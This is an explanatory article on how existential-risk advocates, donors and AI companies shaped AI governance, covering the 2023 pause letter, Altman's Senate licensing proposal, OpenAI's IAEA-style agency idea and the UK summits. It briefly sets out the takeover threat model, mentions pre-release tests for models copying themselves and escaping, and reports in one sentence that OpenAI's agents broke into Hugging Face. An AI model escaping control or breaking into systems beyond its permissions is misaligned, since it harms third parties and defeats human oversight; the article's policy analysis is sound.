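# Existential-risk advocates and commercial interests in the making of AI governance institutions

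## The groups, their interests and the institutions in dispute

AI governance is the laws, agencies, agreements and company promises that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023 much of the argument over it has been about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Safety advocates, meaning people and groups who want AI rules mainly because of catastrophic or existential risk, have campaigned for licensing agencies, testing institutes, safety laws and a treaty. AI companies and their investors have backed some of these proposals, fought many, and increasingly written their own. A rule that slows a dangerous technology may also shut out a competitor, so readers can rarely tell from a proposal's text what its backers want from it.

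### The worry and the case for coordination

The campaigns stem from a fear of AI takeover, or loss of control, in which AI systems gain power that humans can no longer check or take back. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) is a hostile critique, but it summarizes the argument adequately. According to this argument, more intelligent beings outcompete less intelligent ones, as humans outcompeted the mastodons, and developers are on course to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Such a system would pursue whatever goals its makers had managed to give it, and nobody has solved the very hard engineering problem of matching those goals to human values. If the goals didn't match, the system would remake the world for its own ends, and humanity would be an obstacle. Funders also take this possibility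 seriously. A call for grant proposals from the largest funder, preserved by Longterm Wiki, lists the "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI" among the plausible results of rapid progress.

If one developer believed this and stopped for a year to run safety tests, its rivals would carry on and take its customers, staff and next round of investment. The dangerous system would arrive at about the same date, from a company that may care less about safety. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but none gains by going first. This leads to demands for a rule that binds everyone, by law within a country and by treaty between countries. The same premise can also justify joining the race, on the reasoning that if someone will build the system anyway, a careful company should be among the leaders.

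Landau-Taylor doubts that slowing AI development would help, arguing that proponents have never shown why more time would produce more care, and that a delay could just as easily push the critical moment into a period of worse government. A second objection is that a state persuaded that AI decides the future may prefer to build it for its army. The first objection applies more to a simple pause than to a rule that forbids release until a model passes a specified test. The second is harder to dismiss, because advocates cannot make their case to governments without telling them how powerful the technology is.

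### Before 2023

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit then less than a year old, gathered AI researchers and technology executives in Puerto Rico. The meeting produced an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial. According to Landau-Taylor, Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed it and within months were among the founders of OpenAI. FLI's next large meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced 23 principles, one of which asked developers to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety. Thousands of people signed the principles, but no body existed to enforce them. Funders of AI safety also funded AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, was an early investor in DeepMind, now part of Google. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit,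 and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei (Karnofsky is married to Daniela) left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a company that would put safety first. Landau-Taylor concludes that the people most afraid of the AI race started it. The sequence of events supports the weaker claim that they supplied some of its founders and early capital. Nobody knows how fast AI would have developed without them.

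### Who wants what, and who pays

Safety advocates today range from laboratories that study how to keep AI systems under control to lobbying offices in Washington and groups that organise street protests. The prohibitionists among them want to stop the development of superintelligence, not just regulate it. Few of these groups sell anything, so most depend on donations, and there are few large donors. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is by far the largest. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its AI commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Those sums cover technical research, security and recruitment into the field, but they do not show how much it spends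 on policy advocacy, the figure that would matter most for the contests over legislation.

The mid-2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists about ten other funders. Many of its numbers are estimates. Its forecasts for 2026 total roughly $1.8 billion, with some double counting, and Coefficient accounts for more than half. The table lists four funders and their ties to the industry.

| Funder | Source of the money | Yearly sum | Tie to AI companies |
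|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $351m on AI in 2025 | The couple invested early in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | About $35m in 2025 | Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute | Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift | $46.2m in 2025, all activities | Accepts no money from AI companies |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | About $250m on AI safety expected in 2026 | Part-owner of OpenAI |

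Tallinn's published priorities are unusually blunt for an investor in two AI companies. They include certificates for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches.

FLI has the most freedom of the four because it has an endowment that a dissatisfied donor cannot withdraw. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens with a nominal value of $665.8 million, and part of the proceeds became the endowment, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* lists spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Buterin has since complained that FLI turned towards cultural and political advocacy and that it realised about $500 million from the tokens when he had expected $25 million at most, according to *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future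 of Life Institute*, a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX.

Moskovitz belongs to both camps and seems uncomfortable about it. The couple's early stake in Anthropic was worth billions of dollars when the company went public in November 2026, though they had moved it into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. A New York Times report, which Matrice Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes him as saying that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." Anthropic's staff may soon rival the older donors. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion at the offering price, and the company matches employees' gifts of shares. Animal welfare and global health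 will compete for that money. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock before spring 2027, so it can have paid for little of the campaigning between 2023 and 2026. But Coefficient cites the expected wave of donations as one reason to expand its grantees now.

Some people inside the movement think this will corrupt it. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (EA is effective altruism, the movement for evidence-driven giving from which many safety donors come) compares safety groups to an institute that tests drugs on the manufacturer's money. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute becomes somewhat less able to say that a drug does not work. Groups that live on Anthropic-derived wealth would likewise find it harder to say that Anthropic needs constraining. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives a current example. After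 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help investigate, and Redwood's money comes from Coefficient. Neither piece shows a grantee softening its criticism of a company. The argument doesn't depend on such a case, because it concerns what groups could say without risking their funding, but that also makes it difficult to test. Moskovitz's rebuke shows that a holder of such wealth can still criticise its source, though this is easier for a billionaire than for a grantee with staff to pay.

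Frontier developers are the few companies that make the most capable general models, and they depend on customers and investors for money. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They want freedom to release products, one national set of rules instead of fifty state ones, and protection from ruinous lawsuits. Some of their leaders also say they fear an AI takeover. The companies also spend money on politics. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, on the condition that the money not be used in candidate elections (Anthropic 2026).

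Venture investors hold stakes in many young companies and fear rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Marc Andreessen, whose firm is among the most active of these investors, published a manifesto in 2023 that lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies. Companies that release open models have a more specific grievance. They publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) observes that anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards at little cost. A law that holds the original developer responsible for every later use would therefore come close to banning open releases, while it would only inconvenience companies that keep their models closed.

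Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, earn more when they sell more computing power, no matter who buys it. A duty to publish safety plans barely affects them, but an export control or an international cap on computing power would directly cut their sales.

Other groups worry about harm AI is already doing. Civil rights organisations object to biased automated decisions and surveillance, children's advocates to chatbots that form attachments with minors, and unions to lost jobs and pay. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, make the labour case against the safety advocates' priorities. They cite research that found a 21% fall in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, and they want support for displaced workers and payment for the creators whose work trains the models. They also want these groups to take part when governments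 write the rules, so that companies don't write them alone.

Relations between these groups and the safety advocates have often been bad. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) describes two camps, "doomers" and "ethicists". Many ethicists regard talk of extinction as hype or a trick to distract from present harm, while many doomers regard present harm as trivial by comparison. While the two camps fought, technology companies and investors organised against both. Toner saw one side of this closely because she sat on OpenAI's board until the failed attempt to remove its chief executive in 2023.

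### The institutions in dispute

The proposals fall into six kinds, listed here roughly in order of how much control they take from developers. Liability could constrain developers more or less than its position in the list suggests.

- Voluntary commitments: companies promise, for example, to test models before release, and face only embarrassment if they do not.
- Testing institutes: government bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine models for dangerous abilities, usually with the developer's consent.
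- Transparency laws: developers must publish safety plans or report serious incidents, but still decide for themselves what to release.
- Liability: courts make a developer pay for harm its model has caused, which gives it a reason to prevent harm that a court would survive to judge.
- Licensing: a developer needs official approval before it trains or releases a model.
- Treaty bodies: states accept common limits and some means of checking on each other, the only arrangement here that could bind rival countries.

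Some proposals combine these kinds of institution. Arnold and Toner propose independent evaluators, outside bodies that test models or check safety practices, under a public overseer like the one that supervises the auditors of listed US companies. They present this, along with incident reporting, disclosure and clear liability, as an agenda that both feuding camps could support, and they leave out licensing and treaties. Ball instead proposes letting developers opt in to inspection by government-authorised private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Safety advocates and developers could each find something to like in that proposal, but it would weaken liability, another tool on the list.

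### Capture, Baptists and bootleggers

Economists have two standard accounts of why companies would support rules on themselves. The older one is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. It is usually traced to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase never occurs there. Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and benefits from it. An industry may want four things from the state's power to coerce, which no company has: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Subsidies look the most attractive, but new firms can enter the industry to share them, whereas a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms.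 Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry equally. Voters would have rejected the quota if asked, but they cannot vote on every issue and must leave such decisions to representatives.

Stigler points out that the board that regulated American airlines had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks, Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Stigler also compared weight limits across 48 states and found them looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where roads were good. Together,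 these three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks.

A licence for frontier AI is the sort of entry control that Stigler had in mind, and rules that open models cannot meet resemble the railways' use of weight limits. But Stigler's article also found, though critics of AI regulation seldom mention it, that politics gives small firms more influence than the market does. Under the oil scheme, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. Exemptions for small AI developers fit that pattern. Later scholars have also qualified the main thesis. An admiring essay in ProMarket says the article overclaims. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises a reassessment by the economist Sam Peltzman, who allows that a rule may improve safety on balance and still favour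 large firms. One of his examples is drug approval, where proving that a medicine is safe and effective costs a great deal and big companies can more easily afford it.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalled going to Washington in the 1970s to teach regulators economics. He found that many already knew it, and that some industries under costly rules were afraid of losing those rules. His explanation was a coalition, which he named after two groups that support Sunday closing laws. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because closed bars send drinkers to illegal sellers. The regulator is also content, because anyone can see whether a bar is open. The two groups need not meet or even like each other. The moral campaigners give the rule its public justification, and in the most successful cases the public concern is genuine, as it was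 with alcohol.

In AI policy, the theory helps identify likely allies but does little to show whether a rule is wise. The fact that bootleggers gain from a law does not prove that the Baptists are wrong about drink. Yandle's point that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules that are easy to enforce also applies to AI. It helps explain the appeal of the compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of calculations used to train a model, such as 10^26 operations.

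A trigger of that kind can change which companies a law favors, even if the safety duties stay the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year in staff, audits and paperwork. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is 0.02% of revenue. For a company with $10 million, it is 20%, which is probably enough to keep it out of the market. The law therefore protects the incumbent if it applies to everyone. With a threshold of $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing, the large one still pays its 0.02%, and any advantage the law creates goes to the small company.

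Thresholds can also become outdated. Ball warns that today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold for model size ends up covering smaller firms that cannot afford to comply. Ball also warns that thresholds set before 2025 missed some of the newer reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to extra training late in the process. Ball would attach the duties to companies instead of models. That deals with changes in technology, but legislators would still have to decide which companies to cover.

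## The 2023 appeals for a pause, a licence and an international agency

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. By the end of May, four short texts had carried the argument about existential risk from specialist circles to the US Senate. Safety advocates wrote two and OpenAI wrote two. Only the earliest, an open letter asking for a pause, would have required leading developers to change their plans that year.

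### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to include every key developer and be verifiable by outsiders. If the companies would not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for permanent institutions, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI output, certification, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Legislators have since argued over most of these proposals. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days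 later, stressed that it was not asking anyone to halt AI research in general or to withdraw products already on the market.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" used OpenAI's own words to argue for a pause. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced of them should agree to limit the growth of computing power. The letter replied, "That point is now."

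Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were declining to comment at the time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

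Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the call for a pause at a Senate hearing on 16 May, officially recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He said OpenAI had waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4, was not training its successor and had no plans to do so in the next six months. By that account, the pause would have barely affected OpenAI, yet he rejected it. He preferred standards that a model must pass before training, and he asked what anyone would do when the six months ran out. His question was reasonable, because the signatories had set a minimum length for the pause but had not said what should happen if the developers failed to agree on protocols.

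Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, told the same hearing that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He would rather have stopped companies from releasing systems to 100 million people without outside review. So the signature count overstates support for the letter's literal demand. No leading developer paused, but Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked every witness about the letter.

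### Altman's licence

Senator Dick Durbin said at the hearing that he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any development effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Before release, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

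Altman (2023) was more cautious in the written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He suggested that the government "consider" licensing or registration above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", with incentives to comply. This left room for a much weaker institution than the one he described aloud, because registration only informs a government that a model exists, while licensing lets it refuse the model.

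Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which models should need a licence. Altman answered that a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licences were meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most mental tasks, and not for models with the capabilities of 2023.

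IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for risky uses of AI, with no regulation of the technology itself. Hirono pointed out that this would be difficult because the same model can produce a joke or an election fraud. Under questioning, Montgomery conceded that some tools might need a licence and that she could imagine a specialised agency one day. Hawley doubted the idea of an agency because he thought agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they watch. He wanted Congress to let injured people sue instead. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would easily outmanoeuvre any agency that lacked money and scientists.

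Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework with a licensing body in September 2023. Congress did not enact it.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, either by joining a project run by major governments or by agreeing to cap the yearly growth in AI capability. They also expected that the world would eventually need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. The new agency would inspect systems above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance, and restrict how widely developers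 could deploy them. Companies could first follow its likely rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. Models below the threshold, including open ones, would not need licences or audits.

The IAEA has narrower powers than the body OpenAI proposed, which would combine the agency's inspection work with part of a national regulator's. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors check the declarations. They weigh and sample material, seal containers and watch stores with cameras to find out whether a "significant quantity" has gone missing, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. If inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's board can refer it to the UN Security Council, but it cannot close a plant. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors. Senators Lindsey Graham and Peter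 Welch had the American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in mind when they spoke of licensing AI.

The nuclear comparison works best for hardware. Advanced chips are physical, few companies can make them, and large data centres use a lot of electricity. OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy for this reason, and Altman told senators that the chip supply chain gave the United States leverage over other countries. The comparison works less well for models. A trained model is a file that someone can copy, and an inspector who fails to find a dangerous ability cannot be sure that it is absent. The computing power needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant. Ball puts the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% and expects any given capability to become about ten times cheaper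 within a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million two years later, and inspectors would have far more sites to find.

The politics of nuclear and AI inspection also differ. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the weapons programmes of five recognised nuclear powers outside ordinary inspection, but an AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, where the leading developers are. The states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. OpenAI did not say what an AI treaty would offer in return. Graham told Altman that no arrangement would work without China. Altman replied that the controls needed to have global effect but did not require a world organisation.

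OpenAI also explained why it did not propose a ban. It said stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail, because costs were falling and the number of developers was growing. The same trends would make it harder for OpenAI's proposed agency to enforce a cap, since it would have to find hidden training runs. Its one advantage over a ban would be that developers who submitted to inspection could keep building and selling.

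### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which consists of one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did. The organisers confirmed each signatory by email or in person.

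Altman had been less direct at the Senate hearing two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction risk. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, suggested he might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that Altman had never told them what it was. When pressed again, Altman said the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

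People who wanted different institutions could sign the statement because it ranks a problem without specifying who must do what. Bengio, who had asked for a pause in March, and Altman, who had refused one in May, both signed. Someone who wanted to halt superintelligence could agree with it, and so could someone who wanted to build it before a less careful rival did. The comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics don't settle the choice of institution either, since inspectors verify nuclear treaties while health agencies mostly advise governments on pandemics. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, cited cooperation over nuclear war as a model but did not propose a specific body.

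The organisers wanted only to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. By that measure they succeeded. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public weighs risks, notes that the question soon reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. But the signatures do not show support for any particular law. Signing FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence is a much greater commitment, because it calls for a prohibition.

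### The capture accusation

Marc Andreessen made the case against the company heads in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used Yandle's terms, with the Baptists as people who sincerely feared AI and the bootleggers as executives who would profit if the government approved a few AI vendors and so protected them from start-ups and open models. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of lobbying for regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. All three critics had stakes of their own, though that alone does not make them wrong. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, Meta was giving away its model weights, and Ng ran a fund that builds AI companies.

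If they were right, the largest developers should have favoured licensing, wanted thresholds low enough to cover smaller rivals, and pushed for strict rules once a legislature began drafting them.

| Company | Position in 2023 | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A licensing agency, with start-ups and open models below a high threshold exempt | Sold access to closed models |
| Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them | OpenAI's largest investor |
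| Google | No single new AI agency; existing regulators in each sector, with central guidance | Sold access to closed models |
| Anthropic | Safety tests that powerful models must pass before release | Sold access to closed models |
| Meta | No executive signed the extinction statement | Released model weights |
| IBM | No new agency; rules for risky uses | Sold AI services to businesses |

Support for approval before release came from companies with closed models, which fits the accusation. Google's position does not fit, because a licence would have protected Google at least as well as it would have protected OpenAI.

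The thresholds weaken, but do not refute, the accusation that licensing was a plan to shut out rivals. Altman told senators that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI and Google, and he warned against any burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". But he also saw a benefit in having only a few developers at the frontier, since regulators would have fewer to watch. A high threshold exempts today's start-ups, but a start-up that grew into a serious competitor would then need a licence.

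The drafting test is clearer evidence against the critics. The most advanced Western bill of 2023 was the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI lobbied in Brussels for lighter duties on its general-purpose models. A company seeking a barrier against rivals would have welcomed heavy duties that it could afford and they could not. OpenAI's conduct fits the simpler motive of avoiding costs now while supporting rules that would apply later.

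Ball opposes a central AI regulator but thinks the critics are wrong about how the industry behaves. He writes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He says large firms have instead exploited existing rules, and his only example is Amazon's growth under American antitrust law. The licensing proposals of 2023 are exceptions to his claim about lobbying. He worries about capture more broadly, because regulators come to depend on the expertise of the companies they oversee, even without corruption. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could also use a central agency to slow AI products that compete with them, for example by having it require a licensed professional to review the output.

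Another reply, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), is that executives usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did, and that frightening legislators is a risky way to avoid regulation. Risto Uuk works for FLI, so the paper is not a neutral source. This argument is a fair objection to the claim that the companies want no rules at all, but it is weaker against Andreessen's version, in which they want rules that keep others out. A company can also play down the dangers of the product it sells today while stressing those of one that nobody has built. OpenAI came close to this in its superintelligence post, which described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies.

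### The dispute with researchers of present harms

The first reference in the pause letter is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors described the harms of large language models, including the biases they absorb from their training text. In a public reply on 31 March 2023, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors objected that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" was hype of the kind they had warned against. They argued that the harms came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without consent, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power. They agreed with FLI about watermarking, and also wanted regulation to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They regarded the prospect of an AI apocalypse as a distraction from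 that work.

The letter had made some effort to cover both kinds of harm. Its signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs before loss of control. They also cited *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. On that view, much of the work on present harms also reduces existential risk. The two sides still disagreed about whom to trust. At a conference in June 2023, Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had invested heavily in AI companies and were now warning the public about AI, and that month the journal *Nature* ran an editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a complaint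 from the global South that ranking extinction first reflects the fears of rich countries, while misinformation had already done damage in Kenya before large language models existed.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while pressing for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and draws politicians towards laws about future systems. The second is that if these effects occur, people neglect real harms. The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from them.

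The paper replies that critics have not shown the causation the first premise needs. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that growth more simply, and also explains why the fear spread. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about AI takeover, and politicians continued to legislate on present harms such as deepfakes. The second premise fails if attention can grow. As evidence that it can, the paper cites steady or rising web searches for AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it, though these are rough measures. The paper also concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do little against a system that escapes control.

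They are least convincing on the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future, for which they find limited evidence. The OpenAI texts of May 2023 provide some. Altman said the licence was not for current models, and the proposed international agency would concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. The licence's high threshold is some evidence that OpenAI was not trying to burden its rivals, but it would also have exempted the product OpenAI was selling. However, the senators were not distracted. They spent most of the hearing on elections, jobs, copyright, privacy and children, and near the end Altman had to ask them to make time for more capable systems as well.

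*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments on the general public, with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, a source of immediate harm, or a benefit. They worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured what individuals said after reading headlines, so they cannot show where governments and foundations send their money and staff. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals and treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

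There are also signs that extinction is a poor subject for a mass campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth or to see themselves in the story. An advocate who accepts this has a practical reason to campaign on present harms, whatever the philosophical merits. FLI had already moved in that direction in October 2023, when it joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in an open letter that presented AI licensing as an answer to both present harms and emerging threats.

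## The AI summits and the government testing institutes, from Bletchley to the Paris Call

Britain was the first country to build an institution in response to the appeals of 2023. That March, a government white paper had said only that existential risk was high impact and low probability. By November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had set up a body to test frontier models and brought together 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park to discuss them. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and then a second Paris declaration in November 2026. None of the resulting texts is legally binding.

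### How Britain came to host a summit

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they first discussed the British economy, then Sunak surprised them by turning to the risks of AI and asking why they had signed the extinction statement. He also got each of them to promise British officials access to new models before release.

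Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the Financial Times in April that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. In June Sunak put him in charge of a £100 million taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised the taskforce the same freedom to act as the one behind Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, but agreed to sell such holdings when he took the post. Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit for Sunak, urged attendees at an effective altruism conference that month to consider working in government.

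AI safety donors had paid for much of the expertise the government drew on. The taskforce's partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities. Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.5 million to ARC Evals' parent organisation. Two think tanks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked with staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on a paper that explored licensing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience then presented the paper to Sunak's advisers.

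Andrea Miotti, himself a safety advocate and then at the safety company Conjecture, was among those who called this regulatory capture. He said that close ties had made this branch of effective altruism "very subservient to the AI companies". Open Philanthropy replied that many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. The advisers and donors explain the form of the British response better than its timing. Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said such groups had petitioned the government for years and had probably not got any better at it: "I just think the world's gotten worse." By May 2023 ChatGPT was famous, and the people who built such systems were saying that the danger was real.

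Groups concerned with present harms had much less access. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) describes an open letter that more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak on 30 October, two days before the summit. Its organisers were Connected by Data, where Cantwell-Corn worked, the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, whose member unions represent 5.5 million workers. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO also signed. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks, and gave examples of current harms, such as workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers profiled by postcode. They wanted to participate as equals, which a wider agenda alone would not have allowed.

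### Bletchley and Seoul

Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He was calmer in public, and Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk, although the consequences would be very serious if it did materialise.

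He got most of the wording he wanted. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) refers to "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It attributes the danger to misuse and problems of control, but never mentions extinction. It also mentions the protesters' subjects of bias, privacy and fairness, though few of the protesters attended the summit.

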